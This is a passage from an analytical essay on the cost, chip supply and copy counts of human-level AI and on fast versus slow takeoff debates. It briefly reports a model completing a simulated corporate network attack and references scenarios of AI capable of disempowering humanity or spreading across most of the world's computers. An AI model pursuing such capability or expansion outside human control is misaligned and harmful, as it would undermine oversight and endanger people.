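Price lists are a poor guide to these costs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Astra matched Fable's score on the general index at about 40% of the cost per task. On a separate test of coding agents, Astra cost about 60% as much as Fable, mainly because it used fewer tokens.

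Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

### From a hundred times human cost to parity

The length of the expensive period depends on how far above human cost the system starts and how fast its cost falls:

years until parity = log(starting cost ÷ human cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

A system that starts at 100 times human cost takes two years to match human cost if its cost falls tenfold a year, and 2.9 years if it falls fivefold a year. The table also includes the threefold rate for algorithms alone, and the slowest and fastest rates that Gundlach and colleagues found for different levels of science score.

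| Yearly fall in cost | Starts at 10 times human cost | Starts at 100 times | Starts at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.3 years | 8.7 years | 13 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 31 times | 8 months | 1.3 years | 2 years |

How fast the cost falls each year matters as much as where it starts. A system that starts at 1,000 times human cost and gets cheaper at the fastest rate matches human cost sooner than one that starts at 10 times and gets cheaper threefold a year.

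If current agents cost about 3% as much as people on the tasks they can do, relative cost would have to rise more than 3,000 times for the first human-level system to cost 100 times as much as a person. By Ord's rule of thumb, 3,000 times more inference is equivalent to nearly 300 times more pre-training. A developer that paid for this much inference would reach human level earlier than if it had waited for better training or better methods to bring the cost down. Heavy inference can therefore make the first human-level system arrive sooner without delaying the first cheap one.

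The system would reach cost parity with people at different times for different jobs. At $1,200 an hour, it would cost ten times as much as the engineer but sixty times as much as a clerk who earns $20 an hour. If both jobs needed the same amount of computing, the system would cost the same as the engineer after 1 to 1.4 years at Denain's rates and the same as the clerk after 1.8 to 2.5 years. The clerk's work would probably need less computing, though.

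The system would become as cheap as a person for its developer before it did for customers, because the developer doesn't pay the markup. With a markup like Anthropic's, a system sold at seven times an engineer's wage would cost the developer about as much as an engineer. The developer could therefore use copies in its own work about a year before anyone else could afford them.

Even if the system costs the same to run as a person, there may not be many copies. Suppose a cluster could have run 300,000 copies of an ordinary model but runs only 3,000 of the expensive one. If better algorithms cut the computing power each copy needs to a third every year, and the developer's computing capacity doubles every seven months like the world's, the number of copies would grow about tenfold a year and reach 300,000 after about two years. That growth depends on chips continuing to arrive at the current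 pace.

### Scarce superhuman work and abundant expert work

Greenblatt accepts that the first systems to match top human experts could be expensive. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, he estimates how many there might be. He starts from the roughly $5 billion a year that OpenAI was then spending on computing, or $570,000 an hour, and assumes that this triples every year. After three years it would be about $15 million an hour. If an expert costs $300 an hour and the AI costs ten times as much, that budget would pay for the equivalent of 5,000 experts working at once. Since the AI can work about four times as many hours as a person, it would do the work of 20,000 human experts.

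His spending forecast has held up well. Tripling $5 billion twice gives $45 billion, and OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. The same calculation with that budget gives about 7,600 experts, even if OpenAI used all of its computing for them and none to serve customers or train models.

Greenblatt doesn't expect the shortage to last. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini about a year and a half after GPT-4, and it was about 100 times cheaper and perhaps as capable overall, which is a drop of roughly 20 times a year. He chose this example because it was striking, but he also expected AI to be speeding up AI research by the time of the shortage. If costs fell 50-fold a year, 20,000 AI experts would become a million in one year.

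He later said that the expensive period might last three months or less. For a system that starts at ten times human cost to reach parity in three months, its cost would have to fall 10,000-fold a year. His own example and the measured declines are all far slower. Parity would take about nine months at the 20-fold rate, and a year or more at the rates that Denain and Gundlach and colleagues found. Reaching it in three months would require AI systems to speed up research enormously while they were still scarce and expensive.

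Greenblatt also argues that when expert-level work becomes cheap, superhuman work could become affordable too. Suppose that spending ten times as much on each task produces clearly superhuman work instead of expert-level work. When expert-level work costs ten times as much as a person, superhuman work costs a hundred times as much, and hardly anyone uses it. Once expert-level work costs a tenth as much as a person, superhuman work costs the same as a person. A developer could then have a very large number of expert-level workers and a smaller number of superhuman ones, all running the same model with different amounts of computing. Greenblatt thinks this could bring additional risks, because people would have to deal with superhuman systems just as AI became able to replace experts on a large scale.

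Customers already face a milder version of this choice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on a set of business problems. That is more than 100 times the $0.03 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that scored 12 points lower.

The owner of a human-level system would face the same choice with every task. Greenblatt notes that when inference can be used for either better work or more of it, running copies at top-expert level may not be the best use of the chips. Thousands of slightly weaker copies might achieve more on jobs that split easily into parts, such as testing software. A few very good copies might be worth the money for a decision where one mistake would be expensive. The first system able to match the best experts might therefore spend most of its time on less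 demanding work.

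## How far do chips, and specialised chips in particular, limit the number of copies?

A developer that wants to run more copies than its own cluster can handle has to get chips from somewhere else. If human-level AI runs on chips that data centres already use for other work, the developer can rent them and load the model. If it needs chips made specially for it, the developer can't run the extra copies until somebody has manufactured and installed those chips.

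Suppose the system needs a new kind of chip, and factories can produce it as fast as Broadcom now supplies Google's AI chips. Epoch AI puts those shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If production doubled every nine months, total output would take about 17 months to match the 20 million H100-equivalents that the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Designing the chip would first take two to four years, according to *AI ASICs Explained*, a trade guide from Hashrate Index. Part of that wait would be over before human-level AI arrived, because researchers would have needed some of the new hardware to finish the system.

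Today's AI fits the first case. The leading models run on a few families of chips that also do many other jobs. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that existing factories can switch between chip designs easily, so even a new design might not take long to produce in volume if it suited those factories.

### From graphics processors to brain-like chips

*AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that AI chips are fast and efficient at the calculations AI needs because their designers accept worse performance on other calculations. The more closely a chip fits one kind of program, the more its owner loses if the program changes.

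Graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's, are the most flexible AI chips. The same GPU can train a language model, run copies of it or choose which advertisements to show, so its owner can move it between jobs by changing the software. GPUs have improved despite this flexibility. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the H100, released in 2022, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016.

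Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are built around the multiplications that neural networks use most. Both can train and run models, but programmers have to adapt their software to them.

| Chip | Cost per H100-equivalent | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 700 watts |
| Google TPU v5e | $13,600 | 1,130 watts |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,400 | 410 watts |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $5,900 | 740 watts |

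*Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of each chip's cost, power and computing capacity.*

The costs aren't quite comparable, because the Nvidia figure is a customer's price, while the Google and Amazon figures seem to be closer to what those companies pay their suppliers. Power use is a fairer comparison. For the same amount of computing, the v6e needs about 40% less power than the H100, but the older v5e needs about 60% more.

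Some chips are meant mainly for inference. Groq's chips keep the model in memory on the chip itself and can read it at about 80 terabytes per second, according to Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, an anonymous project whose figures are rough. That is ten times as fast as Nvidia's B200, so each copy can write very quickly. But one Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need about 300 chips, and one with a trillion parameters, at half a byte each, more than 2,000.

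Developers are buying specialised inference hardware. OpenAI has committed to up to 750 megawatts of capacity over three years from Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, according to ABI Research's *Data Center Infrastructure Strategies Reshape as Agentic AI Demand Scales*. Hashrate Index estimates that specialised chips save 50 to 67% per token at large scale, though it includes TPUs and Trainium in that group. Owners have to keep the chips busy to benefit, because some, including Cerebras's, draw 10 to 60% more power when idle than Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs do.

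A more extreme design builds one model's parameters into the circuit. The chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory, which saves energy and removes one of the main delays in generating each token. But the chip can run only that model, so an improved version requires new chips.

That is a serious drawback when better algorithms cut the cost of a given ability about threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated. If the chip takes a year to make, a GPU running a newer model will cost a third as much to use by the time the chip arrives. The chip therefore has to start out three times cheaper to run than a GPU to match it on delivery, and nine times cheaper to match it a year later. A chip that started 20 times cheaper would stay cheaper for about 21 months after delivery. It might suit a developer that wanted a huge number of copies of a model that was already good enough.

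Neuromorphic, or brain-like, chips store data where they process it, and their artificial neurons typically send signals only when something changes, so most of the chip can stay inactive and use very little power. Today's language models do a large amount of arithmetic for every token, so developers would probably have to redesign and retrain them to benefit much from these chips. Epoch AI's sales estimates cover GPUs and chips like Google's and Amazon's, but not neuromorphic chips. If human-level AI turned out to need neuromorphic hardware, the existing stock of AI chips would be little help in running copies.

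### Nine times OpenAI's share

Some of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 had not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

The five leading developers were using about 6.1 million of them, according to the sum of Epoch AI's central estimates. So roughly 60% of the working capacity was outside those developers if 16 million were running, or about half if 12 million were. Smaller developers used some of it, and people running open-weight models used more. Much of the rest went to choosing which posts and advertisements to show on social media, to generating images and video, and to work in fields such as biology and robotics.

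OpenAI, probably the largest user of AI chips, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Taking over every working AI chip in the world would have let it run about nine times as many copies. That is a big increase, but far less than the thousandfold or millionfold overhang that Shulman and Sandberg thought a long delay in software might produce.

The number of copies the world's chips could run depends on how many chips each copy needs. By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, 480,000 H100-equivalents running GPT-5 could do as much work as 7 million people, on the tasks GPT-5 was capable of. At that rate, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents could do the work of about 230 million people. If each copy of a human-level system instead needed 4,000 chips to itself ($100 million worth at $25,000 each), the world could run only 4,000 copies.

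The stock's doubling time of about seven months means it grows 3.3-fold a year. But Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The stock can't grow faster than sales for long, so its growth should slow to about 2.5-fold a year unless sales start growing faster. They might, since Nvidia has begun shipping its new Rubin chips, which Epoch AI's figures don't yet include.

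Part of this growth comes from better chips. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI (2026). Spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year to supply the rest. AI companies and their suppliers are already investing close to $1 trillion a year in chips and data centres, so spending can't keep growing at that rate for many years unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. If spending levelled off, the stock would still grow, but more slowly.

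### Why capacity for agents grew faster than raw computing

An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, which often isn't what limits the number of copies. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by the same quarter of 2025. The chips' combined top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that AI often uses, grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1).

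Li's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when they come from agents in the middle of long jobs. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, each agent in the calculation already has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results, and each request adds only about 1,000 new tokens. Processing the new tokens takes little arithmetic, so a chip's capacity depends heavily on how many agents' caches fit in its memory and how quickly it can read them. The index also accounts for the speed of the links between chips and whether the chips can use lower-precision arithmetic.

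A chip's memory affects both how many copies it can run and how fast they run. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it runs Llama 70B up to 1.9 times as fast, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay by the investor Wing VC. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 141 for the H200. If the model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H100 has 10 left for the copies' notes and the H200 has 71, enough for seven times as many copies. Their total output rises less than sevenfold, partly because the H200 reads its memory only about 40% faster.

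Most of the growth Li measured came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of the world's capacity to run agents, but only 50% of its raw computing power. According to the index, one GB300, a late Blackwell model, can run eight times as many agents as an H200.

This shortens the wait for a developer with an expensive first system. The developer in the earlier example, which starts with 3,000 copies, would reach 300,000 in about 27 months if its hardware capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, and in about 21 months if it grew 4.6-fold.

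The index estimates what the hardware could do, and real systems do less. When Epoch AI checked it against the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected, but if newer chips fall short by more than older ones, the growth figure of 4.6 is too high. Growth will probably slow in any case. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so new capacity is growing more slowly than the total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, to bring only a 2.2-fold gain over the GB300.

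NVIDIA reports a larger improvement for its own GB300 system, which it says can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. The figure comes from a test by Artificial Analysis that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Requests in that test average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the length in Li's calculation. The figure is also for one model and one speed target, so it is best read as an upper limit.

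### Memory, factories and electricity

TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. It relies on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that etch the finest patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI notes that production grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, so a developer can't get many more chips by paying just one supplier to expand.

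Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, and Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Agents add to the problem. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from text the model has already processed and still has to store. Operators can move some of this stored data to cheaper, slower memory, as SemiAnalysis describes, but then they have to move it back efficiently. Groq's design avoids high-bandwidth memory but needs hundreds of chips for a large model.

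TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on new chipmaking capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and customers were still asking for more. New factories take years to build, but installing finished chips is much quicker. In May 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install chips after delivery. By the end of that year, it needed only weeks.

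Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the memory supply to estimate how many agents the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run. They converted projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory into a number of GB300s, then multiplied by the number of agents each GB300 could run. They estimated that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

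With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, at least 11 times as many. A developer that achieved human-level AI with a model that small would gain more copies than from two years of growth in the chip supply. Li and Bye count hours, though, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Some of the chips may also not yet be installed in a data centre at the end of 2027.

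Electricity adds little to the cost of a copy. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, which costs 10 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while renting the chip costs $2 or more an hour. But a shortage of electricity can limit the number of copies. A million chips need about a gigawatt, plus power for cooling, and they can't run until the grid or a new power plant can supply it. By late 2025, AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to peak demand in New York State. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Nvidia's B200, for example, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. But companies are installing chips faster than efficiency improves.

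### Would the developer outbid everyone else?

All of these limits apply to new chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a company with human-level AI could expand sooner by renting existing chips that other users would otherwise have rented. He was responding to Stewart Hunter and Taylor, who had based some of their estimates on the training cluster alone because they expected fierce competition for any other computing power.

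Byrnes imagines one company whose AI can do any remote job, including starting a business, and another that rents out chips. The AI company can earn more from an hour of computing than any other customer, so it outbids them. It spends the profits on renting more chips, from this provider and then from others, until its copies run on most of the world's computers. If a second company had equally good AI, the two would bid against each other, and the chips would run human-level AI whichever company won.

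He therefore thinks the count should usually include all the world's computers, even those in homes. He guesses that a copy needs about 10^14 operations per second, which would allow 160 million copies on the AI chips running at the end of 2025. But he doesn't expect human-level AI to be a language model, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

Whether a company can outbid everyone depends on how much computing its AI needs:

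highest rent it can pay per chip-hour = value of an hour's work ÷ chips per worker

| Chips per worker | Highest rent, for work worth $50 an hour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $500 |
| 1 | $50 |
| 10 | $5 |
| 100 | $0.50 |

GPUs rent for a few dollars an hour, and rents rose about 30% in early 2026. A company whose AI needed one chip to replace a worker could outbid almost anyone for chips, but if the AI needed a hundred, the company couldn't afford the ordinary rent. Byrnes's argument therefore doesn't apply while human-level AI costs more to run than the people it would replace, except for work valuable enough to justify the price. The company's advantage would also shrink as it expanded, because chip rents would rise and wages would fall, as Hanson expected with brain emulations.

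Another participant in the discussion replied that the company would first need customers, and its revenue could grow only as fast as other businesses chose to buy its services. Providers also can't rent out chips they have already promised to others. In the first round of buying, human-level AI would probably get only a small fraction of the available computing. The company would already have transformed the economy by the time it could outbid everyone else.

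Stewart Hunter and Taylor also expected long-term contracts to tie up some of the chips, and weren't sure how fast the developer could get more. They suggested that a government building human-level AI might refuse to run it on outside machines for security reasons. Byrnes accepted that copies might stay on the developer's own hardware at first, but he expected this to last a few months and doubted that anything the developer did in that time would change what happened afterwards.

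Some of what Byrnes describes is already happening. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, so their share reaches about 80% within five years. That is much slower than Byrnes expects, but these companies are expanding with AI that can't yet do most jobs.

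Contracts would slow the process less than they seem to, because the world's computing capacity is growing quickly. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If every user did the same, with three-year contracts that expired at an even rate, only about 8% of existing chips would become available each quarter. But if the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60% of the capacity at the end of that year is new. A developer that got all the new capacity would control most of the world's computing without anyone breaking a contract. Other companies have ordered many of the new chips in advance, so the developer would have to pay them to give up their orders, much as Anthropic paid xAI.

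It is harder to tell whether a lack of customers would hold the developer back. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, which suggests that chips are scarcer than customers for now. Li and Bye are less sure this will last. If just a fifth of the computing in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenues would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if they kept growing fivefold a year. Human-level AI could do many more kinds of work than today's agents, but businesses would still need time to decide what to hand over to it.

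Many of the world's chips would also be poorly suited to a model with terabytes of weights, which runs slowly unless fast links connect all the chips that hold it. Home computers couldn't run it at any useful speed. To use these machines, the developer would need a smaller version of the system, which might not be able to do all the same jobs.

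## Does cheap copying by itself make the arrival of human-level AI sudden?

Cheap copying can put a new system on every suitable chip within days. How much that changes depends on what the chips were doing the day before, and two common arguments for a sudden takeoff leave this out. AI Impacts calls the first "deployment scaling":

1. Developing the first human-level system takes a large research effort.
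2. Making many more of them takes very little further effort.
3. So a huge number could exist shortly after the first.
4. So the total amount of intelligence in the world, or at least the amount outside human brains, jumps.

The other, "train vs. test", starts from the computing that developers need:

1. Developers use computing to search for a design that works, to train a system of that design, and to run the trained system.
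2. The search takes much more computing than the training, and the training takes much more than the running.
3. So a developer who can afford the search can quickly do a great deal of training, and can then run a vast number of systems.
4. So the number of well-trained human-level systems jumps from zero to a vast number.

Most of these premises are fairly accurate for today's AI, since developers spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, and the cluster used to train a model can run many copies of it. Each argument is weakest at its last step, the inference from the number of human-level systems to a jump in something people care about.

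### Replacing something slightly worse

AI Impacts replies that almost every product, especially software, takes much more effort to design than to copy. If this were enough to cause sudden change, we would see sudden change everywhere. But AI Impacts had verified only about five cases, in any technology, of a single advance worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

Its explanation is that a new product usually replaces a slightly worse one that is already common. A better audio player, for example, can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good, and people with a working player are in no hurry to switch.

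Suppose a developer runs 300,000 copies of a model that each do 90% as much useful work as a person, then switches them all to a human-level system that needs the same hardware. The number of human-level copies goes from zero to 300,000 at once, but the work done rises only from 270,000 workers' worth to 300,000, or 11%. If the old model did a tenth as much as a person, the work would rise tenfold. In both cases, running more copies increases the absolute gain, but the proportional gain is the same as for a single copy.

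AI Impacts therefore concludes that copying may amplify a jump that happens for some other reason, but can't create one. It accepts that human-level software written at the time would have spread fast and changed a great deal, but such software would already have been a huge jump over everything else available. AI Impacts considers "train vs. test" a version of the same argument and similarly weak, but says it may have missed a stronger form.

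The reply relies on two assumptions: that a nearly-as-good version existed, and that people were using it.

### When a system can at last do the whole job

If an AI system can do 95% of a job, a person still has to do the rest. If the next version can do the last 5%, the employer no longer needs that person and can run more copies without hiring anyone to work alongside them. A small gain in ability could therefore cause a large increase in the number of copies people run.

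Long jobs make the threshold sharper. If every step of a job has to go right and the system can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10-step job | 100-step job | 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
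| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Somebody who counted only finished 1,000-step jobs would see almost nothing while reliability climbed from 95% to 99%, and then a rapid change.

Something like this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. But Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. The first completed attack was therefore an improvement of four steps on the earlier model's best attempt.

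Gradualists answer that different jobs have different thresholds. A system that almost never finishes a 1,000-step job may already finish most 10-step ones. AI Impacts adds that people vary in skill and that a machine's advantage over them varies by task, so there is no single point at which AI starts to compete with humans. The total effect could grow smoothly even if each occupation changed overnight. The essay website Reducing Suffering makes a similar point with an imaginary economy of 100 equally important parts. If one part grew tenfold, the whole economy would grow by only 9%.

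People also move to the tasks that AI can't do, which lets a partial system achieve a lot. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates that if AI does a fraction x of all tasks, output rises by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − x)

With unlimited copies it could rise by up to the cube of that number, by his best guess. The gap between the two shows how much plentiful copies would add:

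| Share of tasks that AI does | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise, with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Davidson has only weak evidence for the upper figures. But if he is roughly right, extra copies become more valuable with each task AI takes over, long before it can do every task.

This is less reassuring if AI can't do most jobs because it lacks the same ability. Learning from experience is a plausible candidate, since nearly every job requires it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models still struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. If one new method gave this ability to models that were already strong at everything else, they could cross the thresholds for many jobs together. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* raises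 a similar possibility about judgement. A system that has absorbed the whole internet but can't tell good ideas from bad ones won't have much effect, while one slightly above some threshold of cleverness might.

AI Impacts responds to the problem of uneven skills by arguing that people can often supply the skills a machine lacks. Drivers used computers to find their way long before computers could drive, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. AI Impacts admits that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer reacts faster than any person but can't steer safely, a human driver can't use its reaction speed.

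It also argues that developers will pay heavily to reach a valuable threshold early. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Gunmakers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times more per gun to reach that speed, so the first fast guns would also be much more expensive, and value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, because they brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously per dollar.

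Cheap copying weakens this argument. A gunmaker pays the extra cost again for every gun, but an AI developer pays for extra research and training once and can spread that cost over millions of worker-years, so value for money could still jump. The argument works better if the developer reaches the threshold by spending heavily on inference, because it pays that cost again for every task. Even if ability rose suddenly, the amount of affordable work would then grow more slowly, as the running cost fell over the next year or two.

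### When nobody used the previous version

The better audio player matters little because people already have a decent one. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains why this might not be true of AI. The tasks in a job depend on each other in messy ways, and employers have arranged the work around one person who knows the whole context. Reorganising the work so that a machine can do a fifth of the tasks normally takes a lot of effort and often decades. If AI went from doing a fifth of the tasks to all of them within a few years, many firms would never adopt the partial version. The human-level system would then replace a person working without AI, which is a much bigger step than replacing a person who already uses partial AI.

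Developers may also hold back their best models and use them to improve the next ones. Davidson expects a very fast rollout if a company waits until its systems are superhuman before selling them. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when the first system capable of disempowering humanity arrives.

Copying can produce a jump in output without a jump in ability, if people had been making little use of the ability they had. The Mythos project is a small example. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to look for weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations then rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But earlier models were already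 good at finding weaknesses, and Mythos produced only one minor finding in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Much of the rise may therefore have come from running AI on the problem at a new scale.

A gradualist can reply that large gaps between what exists and what people use shouldn't last, because competitors have good reason to sell what the leader holds back. A second reply is that whatever kept firms from using last year's model will also slow their use of this year's, since extra copies don't remove the need to satisfy regulators or change company procedures. That reply is weaker for a system that can take over a person's whole job, because an employer could give it the same instructions and accounts as a new employee and leave the rest of the office as it is.

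### Christiano's case for continuous takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally that very useful weaker AI will come before human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his reasoning as follows. Anybody who can build something impressive could have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that version would still have been useful. Important inventions should therefore rarely appear without useful forerunners. Even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve in the history of British output.

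World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over a four-year period (19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. This is called a "slow" takeoff, although the world economy has never grown that fast.

He also responds to the argument from copying, saying that human-level AI may be much quicker to deploy than today's AI, but a slightly weaker system would be nearly as quick, so the speed of deployment would increase gradually.

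Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is that humans dominate the planet and chimpanzees don't, though the two species are closely related. If AI just short of human level is like a chimpanzee, it will be of little use, and people will have almost no warning before human-level AI arrives. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers train every model to be useful. AI Impacts agrees, and adds that humans may owe their success more to language and cooperation than to better individual brains. An AI with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was built for office work might be only somewhat worse at it than a person.

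Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated this at length, beginning with Christiano's claim that a slower takeoff means faster progress. Progress is faster because the weaker systems in a slow takeoff are already valuable, so they bring in money and help with research years before human-level AI arrives. In a fast takeoff, the world looks ordinary until shortly before then.

Christiano suggested using AI revenue to test the fast and slow views. Suppose that, on the fast view, takeoff is equally likely to begin in any of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion of annual AI revenue. The slow view requires revenue to pass through the whole range. At $1 billion, roughly what Christiano expected for 2023, revenue has climbed two of the six steps without a takeoff. That rules out a third of the fast view's predictions and multiplies the odds of the slow view by 1.5. Li and Bye project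 about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, with revenue growing fivefold a year, which implies around $200 billion a year now. That is 4.3 of the six steps, and multiplies the original odds by about 3.5.

The test depends on a range that Christiano made up on his opponents' behalf. Steven Byrnes, who believes in a fast takeoff but doesn't think language models will lead to human-level AI, objected that his belief implies nothing about how much money language models make. Rising revenue is weak evidence for anyone who shares his view of language models, but stronger evidence for people who expect human-level AI to grow out of today's models.

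### Davidson's model of a continuous but fast takeoff

A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is hardly higher than the one a millimetre away.

Davidson's model estimates how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. It measures progress in effective compute:

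effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

If better methods let a developer train the same model with half the arithmetic, software quality has doubled. Davidson guesses that AI able to do every cognitive task needs about 10,000 times more effective compute to train than AI able to do 20% of them. The evidence is thin. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of about 100, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about 100,000. He considers a factor as low as 10 or as high as 100 million possible.

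In a simple calculation where effective compute grows about threefold a year, crossing the gap takes eight years. A fuller model of investment and its bottlenecks raises the estimate to 12 years. If AI also does part of the research and adds to economic growth, the estimate falls to five. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and adjusted the results for things the model leaves out.

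| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Simulations | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

*Assuming that AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100.*

The amount of computing needed to run each copy hardly affects these results. Davidson's central guess is that a human-level system would take 10^36 operations to train with the methods of 2020, and 10^16 operations per second to run. He calculates that with a training run that large, there would be enough computing to run about 10 trillion copies by the time the system was ready. There would also be enough to run enormous numbers of the weaker systems that came before it. By letting those systems think longer or make many attempts, developers might automate everything with a training run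 10 to 1,000 times smaller. In the model, this brings human-level AI forward by about five years, so the plentiful computing for copies has an effect before the full-strength system exists.

Davidson's model assumes that progress is continuous, so we can't use it to find out whether progress will be continuous. He puts about a 6% chance on a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress around human level. The model also measures what AI could automate and ignores the delay before anyone uses it. If AI stays under human control, he expects about ten years between AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks and doing more than 95%.

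Several of the model's inputs now look too low. The table compares later estimates with the growth that Davidson expected once investors had recognised AI's potential. The software estimate comes from Greenblatt and Mallen, and the other two follow from Epoch AI's figures on chips.

| Input | Davidson's yearly growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software quality | 1.4 times | 3 to 4 times |
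| Computing per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| World spending on AI chips | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |

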